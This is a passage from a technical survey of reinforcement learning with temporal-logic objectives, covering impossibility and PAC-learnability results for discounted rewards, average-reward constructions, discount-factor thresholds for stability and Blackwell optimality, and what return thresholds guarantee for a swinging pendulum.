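S_j(x) = min{ h(x), max_u S_(j−1)(f(x, u)) }

for j = 1 to d. S_d(x) is the best worst margin over the next d steps. Then use it as the goal margin, starting with R_0(x) = S_d(x):

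R_k(x) = max{ S_d(x), max_u R_(k−1)(f(x, u)) }.

In a deterministic system, R_T(x) is positive exactly when some policy can begin, by step T, a stay of d further steps. Computing R_T takes 1,000 updates when T = d = 500. The computation needs no discount factor because the number of steps is finite, but the policy needs the number of steps left as an input, as it does with a timer.

If the system must reach the goal and stay there permanently, one can compute the avoid value with h as the safety margin and γ = 1, then use the result as the goal margin in the discounted reach equation. This excludes goal states where the system cannot remain in the goal. For example, the rod at rest 0.415 radians from upright has a goal margin of 0.005 but a negative avoid value. If the avoid calculation were also discounted, every state that can be held in the goal would have a value of 0, and the reach calculation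 would have no positive goal margin.

Both calculations need a value for every state, so they can give certain values only for small systems. Tabbara and colleagues classified between 88% and 98% of the state space for three other systems with two to four dimensions. For a five-dimensional bicycle model, they had classified 11.5% when their computer ran out of memory. The lunar lander of De Lellis and colleagues is larger still, with eight dimensions.

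## Whether one discounted reward can be right in every environment

The surrogate rewards for unbounded formulas all contain a constant, such as ζ or a discount factor, that must be close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. In their 2021 framework, Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward can avoid this dependence, even for formulas as simple as "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe".

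### A slow certainty and a fast gamble

The designer knows the states, actions, starting state and goal states, and uses them to choose a reward machine and a discount factor. The choice is right if, for all possible transition probabilities, every policy that maximizes expected return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

The counterexample has four states: a start, a goal, a waiting room and a dead end. From the start, the direct action leads to the goal with probability 1 − f and otherwise to the dead end. The other action leads to the waiting room, from which the system moves to the goal with probability q at each step. If q is above zero, however small, the system eventually reaches the goal from the waiting room with probability 1, so waiting is the right choice whenever f is also above zero. If q is zero, the direct action is right.

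Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival. The direct action then has the expected return 1 − f, and waiting has

γq / (1 − γ + γq).

Waiting has the higher return only if

(1 − γ)/γ < qf/(1 − f).

With q = f = 0.001, this requires γ to be above about 0.999999. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.999 for the direct action and 0.09 for waiting, so the learner chooses the risky direct action. A designer who knew q and f could raise γ far enough, but for every γ below 1, some smaller q makes the ranking wrong again.

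The proof extends this to all reward machines. It scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and starts with q = f = 0. The direct action must then have a higher return than waiting, by some margin ε. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t are together worth at most ε/2. The proof then makes q positive but so small that the system is almost certainly still in the waiting room at step t, and makes f positive but tiny. The expected rewards up to step t hardly change, and later rewards are too small to close the gap. The direct action therefore still has the higher return, although only waiting now reaches the goal with certainty.

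Letting the reward depend on the whole history would not help, because the proof covers such rewards too. Alur and colleagues note that a slightly modified proof gives the same result for safety.

The argument holds only if the system is stochastic and the formula is unbounded. In a deterministic system, a reward of 1 on first arrival is enough. For a bounded formula, a single reward at a fixed step ranks policies correctly whatever the transition probabilities are.

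### Changing the environment along with the reward

Many methods change the environment as well as the reward, for example by ending runs at random. Alur and colleagues therefore define a wider class of translations, called step-wise sampling-based reductions. The designer may build a new system around the old one, adding states, actions and random moves, and must supply a rule that turns policies for the new system into policies for the old one. Each step of the new system may trigger at most one step of the old one, and the probabilities the designer adds must not depend on the old system's unknown probabilities. A program can then simulate the new system by calling a simulator of the old one.

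The reward with two discount factors fits this definition. A state with the smaller factor γ_B can use the larger factor γ if the run ends there with probability 1 − γ_B/γ and the reward in that state is multiplied by γ/γ_B. With factors 0.99 and 0.99999, about 1% of visits to an accepting state would end the run. But each choice of factors gives a different reduction, and the choice that works still depends on the unknown probabilities.

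Learners usually find only nearly optimal policies, so a useful reduction should also be robust. A reduction is robust if, for any tolerance ε > 0, every policy close enough to optimal in the new system translates to a policy within ε of optimal in the old one. Alur and colleagues prove that no step-wise reduction from safety to discounted reward is robust.

The obstacle is that an arbitrarily small change in transition probabilities can abruptly change a policy's probability of staying safe forever, and so reverse which policy is best. Suppose that staying put fails with probability δ at each step, while jumping fails with probability 1 − δ and otherwise leads to permanent safety. At δ = 0, staying always succeeds and jumping always fails. At any δ above zero, staying forever eventually fails with probability 1, so the best policy is to jump at once and succeed with probability δ.

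Expected discounted returns, by contrast, change only slightly when the transition probabilities change slightly. A policy that is optimal in the new system at a tiny δ is therefore nearly optimal there at δ = 0. A robust reduction would have to turn this policy into a nearly safe one for the old system at δ = 0, but the policy corresponds to jumping, which always fails there.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a reduction could at least preserve exactly optimal policies. For discounted rewards and a finite new system, the same continuity rules this out. The new system has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so one of them would have to be optimal for a sequence of δ tending to zero. By continuity, it would also be optimal at δ = 0. But no policy for the old system is optimal both at δ = 0 and at a positive δ. Alur and colleagues also left open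 whether a robust reduction exists when each new step may take any number of old steps. Even if one does, simulating a single new step could take arbitrarily long.

### One safe action and one that is almost safe

A learner does not have to use rewards, which raises the question of whether any algorithm can learn safety with a PAC guarantee. For such a guarantee, the number of samples must be calculable in advance from the number of states and actions, the size of the formula, and the required accuracy and confidence, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

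In their later paper on discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues explain the difficulty using a system with one safe state and two actions. One action always keeps the system in the safe state, while the other has probability δ of making it leave permanently each time it is taken. The learner does not know which action is which.

If a policy stays safe forever with probability at least 0.9 when the first action is the safe one, it must choose that action nearly always. The same policy fails with probability at least 0.9 if the second action is the safe one. No policy is good in both cases, so the learner has to find out which case it is in, and it can do so only by observing a failure. With a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁸, the learner has at least a 99% chance of seeing no failure. The data then look the same in both cases, so any conclusion it draws is wrong in one of them.

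Yang and colleagues turned this into a lower bound in 2021. If the learner may return a bad policy with probability at most β, it needs at least

log(2β) / log(1 − δ)

samples. For β = 0.05 this is about 2,300 samples at δ = 0.001 and 2.3 million at δ = 10⁻⁶. The bound has no upper limit as δ tends to zero, so no number fixed in advance is enough.

Discounted LTL escapes this bound because it gives both actions nearly the same value when δ is tiny.

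### Every formula that finite time does not settle

Alur and colleagues prove impossibility by giving one safety requirement as a counterexample. Yang and colleagues prove it for each unbounded LTL formula, even if the learner can sample any state and action without reaching that state first.

For "eventually always inside", their proof would start with a rod that stays inside forever. This satisfies the formula, but after any finite number of steps the rod could still leave for good and violate it. The proof would then use two environments. In the first, the rod starts in a loop inside the region, and either action keeps it in the loop with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action moves it to a place where it stays inside forever, and the other to a place where it stays outside forever. The second environment swaps the two actions.

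Every policy eventually leaves the loop with probability 1, so its success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The best achievable probability is 1 in both, so a policy can be less than one half below the optimum in at most one of them. The learner cannot tell which environment it is in until it sees the rod leave the loop, so the lower bound applies with p in place of δ.

The roles are reversed for "eventually reach the goal". A run that has not reached the goal does not yet satisfy the formula, but it can still do so at any later time. Yang and colleagues show that at least one of these two constructions is possible for every formula that cannot always be decided within some fixed number of steps.

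They also prove the converse, that every bounded formula is PAC-learnable. The proof combines the environment with an automaton that checks the formula, pays 1 on acceptance and applies a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed is at most

(S A H³/ε² + S² A H⁴/ε) log(1/β),

where S is the number of combined states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps that settle the formula and ε the tolerated shortfall in success probability.

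This bound is finite but can be very large. The pendulum table of De Lellis and colleagues has about 1,520 physical states and 26 torques, and an automaton for the deadlines has about 1,500 states. With H = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the second term alone is about 10²⁷ steps, while their learner trained for between one and ten million steps. The bound covers the worst-case environment of that size and does not use the fact that the clock advances by a known rule.

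Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, each pairing one of five reward schemes (including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues) with one of three standard learning methods. One test used a pair of actions like those above, with "eventually reach the goal" as the formula and p between 0.1 and 0.001. They counted how many samples each algorithm needed before 90% of its runs produced a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. The number rose steeply as p fell, and results in a grid world were similar.

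They describe the growth as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from about 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. Experiments with a few values of p confirm that a sample size that is ample for one environment can be far too small for another that looks the same at first, though they can't prove impossibility.

### Knowing something about the environment

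In the impossibility proofs, δ can be arbitrarily small. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a long enough series of trials without a failure is strong evidence that failure is impossible. With p_min = 0.01, 688 trials of an action reduce the chance of missing a possible failure to below one in a thousand. With p_min = 10⁻⁶, this takes 6.9 million trials. Several algorithms for checking or learning policies from samples rely on knowing p_min, including one that Brázdil and colleagues published in 2014.

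The guarantee depends on the assumed bound p_min being correct. A designer can often justify this bound for a board game or a communication protocol with known error rates. It is harder to justify for a physical machine, because the probabilities of rare faults are unknown.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Roughly, this is how long a finite run must last before it shows, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run would keep repeating. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and the inverse of the permitted failure probability. In the example with two actions, the dangerous action takes 1/δ steps on average to fail, so T grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. The sample bound therefore still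 depends on δ through T, which the user has to know. The paper's experiments suggest that the theoretical bounds are looser than necessary.

One can also ask for safety during learning, which requires prior knowledge even for bounded formulas. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) presents a method that maximises a reward while meeting a bounded specification with a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The learner must know which next states are possible after each action and which of them are sufficiently likely, but not the exact probabilities.

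A weaker guarantee does not fix the accuracy in advance. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 method that, when its time runs out, returns a policy and a bound on the policy's shortfall. In the worst case the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Even this method needs prior knowledge because, according to Alur and colleagues, the number of samples needed for its guarantee depends on the smallest positive transition probability.

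### Average reward instead of discounted reward

Discounting fails in the waiting-room example because it makes late rewards negligible. The long-run average reward per step, by contrast, is unaffected by any finite number of early steps. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 until the system reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The average is 1 if the system ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success in every environment. For safety, a machine that gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards makes the expected average equal the probability of never violating the specification.

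Formulas about what happens again and again are harder. If a machine gives a reward of 1 for every step inside the goal region, a policy that lets the rod drop out once every 1,000 steps, forever, averages 0.999 but always violates "eventually always inside". A policy that keeps the rod inside for good after some point 90% of the time, and otherwise never gets it inside, averages only 0.9. The reward therefore favors the policy that never satisfies the formula. For the formula "p holds infinitely often", Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine that observes only whether p holds makes this kind of mistake in some environment. They left open whether a machine that also observes the states and actions could avoid it.

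Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that, for any ω-regular objective, one discounted reward can be right in every environment. The ω-regular objectives are the requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, and they include every LTL formula.

Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The machine tracks an automaton for the formula. The designer first looks for sets of combined environment and automaton states in which taking one prescribed action in each state keeps the system inside the set forever, returns it to every state repeatedly, and satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step in such a set and permanently stops giving rewards if the policy deviates from the prescribed actions. Without the prescriptions,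 a policy that has to visit a certain state infinitely often could stay elsewhere in the set and still collect the full reward.

If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records those that have occurred and works out the sets from this record. Recording a new transition can restart the rewards after a deviation. A run that keeps receiving rewards repeats the prescribed actions so often that, with probability 1, all their possible outcomes occur, so the set it remains in is also valid under the true transitions. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the best achievable average equals the best achievable probability. A policy whose average is within ε of the best is therefore within ε of the best probability.

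This does not contradict the theorem about robust reductions, because average reward has the same discontinuity as safety. The drawback is the machine's size, since 10 environment states, 3 automaton states and 2 actions give 600 conceivable transitions and so 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible records. But if the possible transitions are known, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

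### A sequence of discount factors

Le and colleagues then return to discounting to learn the average-optimal policy. In round k, their algorithm uses a PAC method to solve a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the best return. The method fails with probability at most 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

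Eventually, every successful round returns an optimal policy. A policy whose average reward is Δ below optimal loses roughly kΔ in discounted return at γ = 1 − 1/k. Once k is large enough, this loss exceeds the permitted error of 1/k, so a successful round cannot return such a policy. Together with the average-reward machine, this proves that optimal policies for every LTL formula are learnable in the limit, which Alur and colleagues had also listed as an open problem.

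No single discounted reward is right in every environment, but a fixed sequence of them is right from some round onwards. The learner can't know when it has reached that round, because a stopping rule with a guarantee would contradict the impossibility of PAC learning. Later rounds also need many more samples. Under Azar and colleagues' bound for a simulator that can sample any transition, the number in round k grows roughly as k⁵, so round 100 needs about 100,000 times as many as round 10.

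### Reach and stay

These obstacles do not arise when the settling time and permanence time are finite. The definition of De Lellis and colleagues and the fixed-stay formula are both bounded, so a reward at a fixed step ranks policies correctly in every environment, and a PAC algorithm exists. If the rod has to stay up forever, no discounted reward is right for all transition probabilities, and no PAC algorithm exists without further assumptions.

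The finite limits have to be part of the formula, because evaluating an unbounded formula on runs of fixed length also makes it learnable but changes its meaning. Alur and colleagues point out that "eventually always inside" and "always eventually inside" then both require only that the rod is inside at the last step.

Learning gets gradually harder as the permanence time grows. Suppose a balancing action fails with an unknown, constant probability at each step. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure within a permanence time of k_p steps is at most 1%, an engineer needs to see about 300 k_p steps without a failure. For the pendulum's 1,000 steps, that is 300,000 steps, or a little over four hours at 20 steps a second. For a permanence time of one year, the engineer needs 300 years of operation without a failure.

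## How close to one the discount factor must be

For each finite environment, some discount factor below 1 is large enough that the policy that is optimal under discounting is also the best in the long run. How large it must be depends on what the system gives up by heading for the goal. In the simplest case, this is a reward it could collect by staying where it is.

### A reward for loitering

Suppose every step in the goal region pays 1 and every step of loitering elsewhere pays Δ, a number between 0 and 1. A system that heads for the goal earns nothing on the way and 1 at every step from step t0 onwards. The two returns are

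Δ/(1 − γ) for loitering and γ^(t0−1)/(1 − γ) for going,

so going is better if γ^(t0−1) > Δ. For Δ = 0.5 and t0 = 101, γ must exceed 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.9931.

| Loitering reward Δ | Smallest γ, arrival at step 101 | Smallest γ, arrival at step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9772 | 0.9954 |
| 0.5 | 0.9931 | 0.9986 |
| 0.9 | 0.9989 | 0.99979 |

For the middle column, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must be about 44, 145 and 950 steps. The trip takes 100 steps in all three cases, so the required horizon depends on the temptation as well as the distance.

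The pendulum's standard reward contains a distraction of this kind. The reward per step is −9.87 for hanging still, 0 for resting upright, and −16.27 at worst. Adding 16.27 to every reward and dividing by 16.27 doesn't change the ranking of policies, and it makes the reward 0.39 for hanging and 1 for resting upright. At γ = 0.99, a swing-up that takes 92 steps is therefore better than hanging, however bad the rewards on the way. For a swing-up that takes all 500 steps, the same guarantee requires γ above 0.9981. A lower γ can be enough, because real swing-ups don't get the worst reward at every step.

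In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) derive the bound γ > Δ^(1/(t0−1)) for rewards that guide a learner towards a goal. They require these rewards to preserve only the set of states in which the system ends up, not the optimal policy. But their proof compares going to the goal only with staying outside it forever, and it assumes that no reward on the way is negative. If the system can also move in and out of the goal region from the first step, earning 1 and 0.5 in turn, it averages 0.75. With t0 = 101, the learner then prefers to stay in the region permanently only if γ exceeds about 0.9971. A reward of −1 per step on the way to the goal raises the requirement to the same value.

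The bound assumes that rewards along the way do not guide the system toward the goal. Schubert and colleagues also consider rewards that rise in levels, …, Δ², Δ, 1. If the system can always climb to the next level within w steps, then γ > Δ^(1/(w−1)) is enough, however long it takes to reach the goal. For Δ = 0.5 and w = 5 this threshold is 0.84, and if every step can lead to a higher level, any positive γ works. However, the rewards shrink quickly with distance from the goal. For Δ = 0.5, the reward ten levels below the goal is about 0.001.

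In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to push a box to a target on a table, with γ = 0.9 and a guiding reward of at most 0.5 outside the goal. Without guidance, the bound would limit trips to six steps. They trained 40 agents with each type of reward. With the guiding reward, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, while no agent did so within 1,500 episodes with the goal reward alone or with potential-based shaping. The guiding reward rose roughly linearly along a planned path, not by a constant factor, so the theorem about levels doesn't strictly cover it.

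A designer can also raise the reward for the goal instead of raising γ. At γ = 0.99 and t0 = 500, the reward for a step in the goal region must be at least 151 times the reward for a step of loitering. The large bonuses that De Lellis and colleagues use have this effect, but in their scheme a larger bonus also requires a larger exit penalty.

### Holding a system at its target

Control engineers usually want a control law to stabilise a system at a target, not just reach it. A law does this if trajectories that start close to the target stay close and converge to it. A discounted-optimal law can fail to stabilise a system even when the system is easy to stabilise.

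Take a system with one number as its state,

x′ = 1.2x + u,

which grows by 20% a step without control. Let each step cost qx² + u², so that q sets the price of being away from 0. The lowest achievable discounted cost from x has the form Px², and the Bellman equation becomes

Px² = min_u [ qx² + u² + γP(1.2x + u)² ].

The best action is u = −1.2γPx/(1 + γP). Substituting it gives

x′ = 1.2x/(1 + γP) and P = q + 1.44γP/(1 + γP).

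Now let q shrink towards zero. If 1.44γ > 1, the positive solution for P tends to a value at which 1 + γP = 1.44γ, and the controlled system becomes

x′ = x/(1.2γ).

It converges to 0 only if 1.2γ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.833. If γ is below 1/1.44, or about 0.694, P tends to 0 and the controller does almost nothing.

| γ | Factor per step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | grows as if uncontrolled |
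| 0.8 | 1.042 | grows slowly |
| 0.85 | 0.980 | falls to 1% of its starting value in 233 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.926 | falls to 1% in 60 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.842 | falls to 1% in 27 steps |

(The state cost has to stay slightly above zero. If q is exactly 0, doing nothing costs nothing, so the optimal controller never acts, whatever γ is.)

At γ = 0.8 the state grows without limit, yet the discounted cost is finite, because x² grows by 8.5% a step while its weight falls by 20%. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap between finite cost and stability for linear systems of any dimension with quadratic costs. The optimal control law guarantees that γ^(k/2) x_k converges to zero, which only weakly constrains x_k itself when γ is small.

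Stability is also a weaker requirement than a deadline. For the state to fall to 1% of its starting value within 50 steps, γ must be at least 0.914, rather than the 0.833 needed for stability. With a vanishing state cost, no γ brings the state down to 1% in fewer than 26 steps.

Raising q lowers the threshold. Setting the factor per step equal to 1 in the equations above gives

γ = 0.2/(0.24 + q),

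which is 0.80 for q = 0.01, 0.59 for q = 0.1 and 0.16 for q = 1. An engineer whose learner becomes unreliable at high γ can therefore stabilise this system by charging more for the distance from the target.

### Stability without linearity

A similar test applies to nonlinear systems. If V(x) is the lowest discounted cost from x and ℓ is the cost of the present step under the optimal action, then V(x) = ℓ + γV(x′), and so

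V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ]/γ.

The value falls at every step if V(x) < ℓ/(1 − γ) everywhere except at the target. This means that the discounted cost still to come must be less than the discounted total of repeating the present step's cost forever, the same comparison as with loitering. If V(x) is at most C times the cost of the present step, any γ above 1 − 1/C is enough. Under the usual technical conditions, such as a cost that grows with distance from the target, the state then converges.

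The test is exact for the example with one state variable but can be very conservative in higher dimensions. De Brusse and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which the optimal law fails to stabilise the system only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, but the test confirms stability only from γ = 0.97 upwards. They derive a weaker sufficient condition that confirms stability from γ = 0.30, and an exact condition that adds a correction term to the value function. If the system's equations are known, engineers can check stability directly from the eigenvalues of the controlled system. Conditions on the value function are useful when an engineer has learned that function and wants to use it to certify stability.

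Their example also shows that raising γ can destroy stability. The system converges without control, so it is stable at γ = 0. A controller with γ = 0.05 reduces the costs of the next step or two, but its actions make the state grow later. De Brusse and colleagues recall that a γ close enough to 1 always restores stability, provided some linear feedback can stabilise the system and the cost penalises every deviation.

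Below the threshold, the state does not have to escape. Change the cost in the one-variable example to x² + |u|, so that even small corrections have a noticeable price. For γ below 0.833, the optimal controller then lets small deviations grow and holds the state at a distance of

(1 − 1.2γ)/(2γ)

from 0. This is 0.4 at γ = 0.5 and 0.025 at γ = 0.8. Control theorists call this practical stability, meaning that the state settles in a neighbourhood of the target that engineers can make as small as they like by adjusting a parameter, here γ. If the goal region is everything within 0.05 of the target, any γ from 0.77 upwards keeps the state inside it, although the target itself is unstable up to 0.833.

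Random disturbances rule out convergence, because each one moves the state. The natural replacement is recurrence, meaning that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target. Suppose that each step of x′ = 1.2x + u adds an independent, normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation s. With quadratic costs, the disturbance doesn't change the optimal law, and if that law multiplies the state by c at each step, the state's long-run variance is s²/(1 − c²). For a goal region of ±5s and a vanishing state cost, the state spends 32% of its time outside the region at γ = 0.85, 6% at 0.9 and 0.7% at 0.99. Under all three laws, the state keeps leaving the region and returning to it.

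### Stabilising without raising γ

A common remedy is to raise γ step by step during learning until the controller is stable. De Brusse and colleagues instead keep γ fixed and look for a stabilising law whose discounted cost is close to the optimum. One method searches for the stabilising law closest to the optimal one. In the two-variable example, starting from (1, 1), the law it found had a cost within 0.1% of the optimum for every γ. A second method minimises an upper bound on the cost from a given starting state, and the law it found had a cost up to 30% above the optimum.

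They also modify policy iteration, which alternates between computing a law's cost and improving the law. Ordinary policy iteration may replace a stabilising law with one that does not stabilise the system. They instead move only a fraction of the way towards the new law, choosing the fraction so that the system remains stable. A small enough fraction always exists, and they prove that no step increases the cost. An engineer can therefore stop after any number of iterations and still have a stabilising law. The method needs a stabilising law to start from and a known model of the system.

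These laws can be slow when the true optimum is unstable. In the one-variable example at γ = 0.8, the optimal law multiplies the state by 1.042 at each step, so the closest stabilising laws have factors just below 1. With a factor of 0.999, the state takes 4,603 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. This law is stable and nearly optimal, but too slow to meet any reasonable settling-time requirement.

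### Long-run averages

For finite decision processes, the usual measure of long-run performance is the gain, the average reward per step over an infinite run. A policy is gain-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, gives a threshold for γ that depends on two properties of the policies, the difference in their gains and their biases. A policy's bias in a state is, roughly, the total amount by which its early rewards exceed or fall short of its gain. Let s be the span of the bias, its largest value minus its smallest. The value function then satisfies

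|V(x) − g(x)/(1 − γ)| ≤ s,

where g(x) is the gain. A difference in gain is divided by 1 − γ and grows without limit as γ tends to 1, while the effect of the early rewards stays bounded. A policy with a lower gain therefore cannot be optimal if

γ > 1 − (g_opt − g)/(s_opt + s),

where g_opt is the highest possible gain and s_opt is the bias span of a gain-optimal policy with the best possible bias. The threshold for the whole system is the largest value of the right-hand side over all states and policies with a lower gain there.

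For the loitering example with Δ = 0.5 and t0 = 101, the gains differ by 0.5 and the spans are 100 and 99. The second span is large because a policy that loiters only at the start would still walk to the goal from any later point. The formula gives a threshold of 0.9975, while the exact threshold is 0.9931. Boone also shows that the bound can be exact. In his example, one policy receives a single extra reward at the start but earns slightly less per step forever. If the extra reward is 10 and the loss is 0.01 per step, γ must exceed 0.999 for the learner to reject the extra reward.

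Small differences in gain are a realistic problem when the requirement is to stay in a goal region. If each step in the region gives a reward of 1, a rod that leaves for one step in every 1,000 has a gain of 0.999, and one that never leaves has a gain of 1. If the second rod arrives 100 steps later than the first, the learner prefers it only when γ is above about 0.99999.

Using the formula directly would require examining every policy that is not gain-optimal. Boone therefore offers a weaker bound that is computable in polynomial time, but only if every policy eventually visits every state. A system that can stay in its goal region forever violates this assumption, unless the region contains every state.

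Gain optimality also does not depend on when the system arrives. Suppose a detour gives an immediate reward of 0.5 but delays the arrival from step 101 to step 102. Both routes have a gain of 1, although the detour misses a deadline at step 101. The direct route has the higher return only if γ^100 > 0.5, so γ must again exceed 0.9931.

### The Blackwell threshold

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also gain-optimal. In the detour example, only the direct route is Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal.

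Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that the classical definition guarantees only that a Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal above some γ. Another policy could tie with it at that γ but do worse closer to 1, and an algorithm might return that policy instead. Above the Blackwell threshold, every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal.

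Every finite system has a threshold below 1 above which the ranking of policies that choose a fixed action in each state no longer changes. For a fixed policy, the value of a state solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many of these policies, so there is a largest γ below 1 at which any two of them change order, and this is the threshold.

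Turning this into a number requires knowing how close to 1 the last change can be. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest general bound so far. The bound applies to systems with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, including games in which an opponent chooses the actions in some states.

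They replace γ by the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. They then compare only policies that differ in a single state, which is enough because a policy is optimal exactly when no single-state change improves it. Each comparison reduces to the sign of a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients. If none of these coefficients exceeds H in size, the polynomial has no positive root below 1/(2H), because for smaller ρ the lowest non-zero term outweighs all the others. Bounding the coefficients shows that any γ with

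(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / [4W M^(n−1) C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)]

lies above the Blackwell threshold, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

For n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, the new bound requires an effective horizon of about 1.8 × 10¹² steps. An earlier bound that Allamigeon and colleagues quote gives about 9 × 10²⁸ steps. With 13 states and the same M and W, the new bound requires a γ so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish it from 1.

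### Systems that need an enormous horizon

The bound is large partly because some small systems need a γ this close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the first state offers a choice between waiting, with reward 0, and gambling, with reward −(2W − 1). The gamble succeeds only if n − 1 random moves in a row succeed, each with probability 1/M, and any failure leads back to the first state. After a successful gamble, the reward is 1 per step forever.

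A sufficiently patient buyer keeps buying tickets, since one of them eventually wins and the prize has no end. With a discount factor of γ, the prize is worth roughly 1/(1 − γ), so a ticket is worth its price only if

1/(1 − γ) is at least about (2W − 1) M^(n−1).

For n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, the chance of winning is one in a billion, and the effective horizon must be about a billion steps. This is about 1,800 times less than the general bound, and whether any system needs a horizon as long as that bound is an open question. The lottery needs a long horizon even when the goal is only to maximize average reward. If the discount factor is below the threshold, the policy that is optimal for discounted reward never buys a ticket, and its average reward is 0 instead of 1.

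Two earlier constructions showed that 1/(1 − γ) may have to grow roughly as fast as 2^(n/3). In one of them, published in 2013, only one state has random transitions, and the result also holds for average reward.

Deterministic systems are much easier if only the average reward matters. Allamigeon and colleagues recover a bound of order Wn³ that Zwick and Paterson proved in 1996. In the new version, it is enough that

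γ/(1 − γ) > 4W C(n+1, 3),

or 660 for 10 states and W = 1. For about 1,520 states, the number in De Lellis and colleagues' pendulum table, the figure is still 2.3 billion. Blackwell optimality is harder even without randomness. For fixed W, the required horizon can grow faster than any power of n, at least as fast as exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for some constant c. The best upper bound is of order exp(c√n log n), with a different constant, and the gap between them remains open.

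These bounds are consistent with the theorem that no discounted reward is right in every environment. Once M is fixed, every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/M, and there are only finitely many environments with given numbers of states and actions. A designer who knows n, M and W can therefore choose a γ that works for all of them, but this γ can be much closer to one than a particular environment requires. The earlier waiting-room example, with four states and probabilities in thousandths, needs an effective horizon of about one million steps, while the general bound gives 40 billion.

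### What a larger γ costs

Allamigeon and colleagues summarise how many iterations or samples it takes to solve discounted problems. When the transition probabilities are known, the number of iterations needed by strategy iteration, a standard method, grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). When they are unknown, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), as in Azar and colleagues' bound. For the ten-state lottery, these factors are 10⁹ for iterations and 10²⁷ for samples.

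For the pendulum the increase is far smaller. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9981, enough to make any 500-step swing-up better than hanging, multiplies the effective horizon by about 5.3 and the sample bound by about 150 for the same absolute accuracy. That is still a large increase for a guarantee the learner may not need. De Lellis and colleagues' five policies succeeded at γ = 0.99 because the swing-up was faster than the deadline required and their bonus made the goal worth far more than hanging.

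If the model is known, linear programming can compute a gain-optimal policy efficiently without any discount factor, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note. Without a model, an engineer might train at several increasing values of γ and stop when the policy no longer changes. This can detect a γ that is too small, but it cannot prove that a γ is large enough. In the ten-state lottery, discounting makes the same wrong policy optimal at every γ up to about 1 − 10⁻⁹.

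## What a return threshold guarantees under randomness and estimation error

The theorem about the threshold σ applies to individual trajectories, but in a random system a learner estimates the average return over many trajectories. Averaging and estimation error both weaken the threshold's guarantee.

### From an average return to a probability

Write J_avg for the expected return of a policy, M for the largest return any trajectory can have, and p for the probability that the policy complies. A compliant run returns at most M. By the theorem of De Lellis and colleagues, any other run returns at most σ. Therefore

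J_avg ≤ pM + (1 − p)σ, which gives p ≥ (J_avg − σ)/(M − σ).

Without a base reward and with the largest permitted bonus, M is σ/γ^k_s, the return of a system that is inside the goal region from step 1. Suppose a policy always arrives at step n and never leaves. It complies with certainty, but the bound credits it only with

(γ^(n−1) − γ^k_s)/(1 − γ^k_s).

For k_s = 500 the credited probabilities are:

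| Arrival step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ tends to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 76% | 80% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 16% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.15% | 0.2% |

Raising γ helps, but only up to the last column, which is the share of the permitted time that the system did not use.

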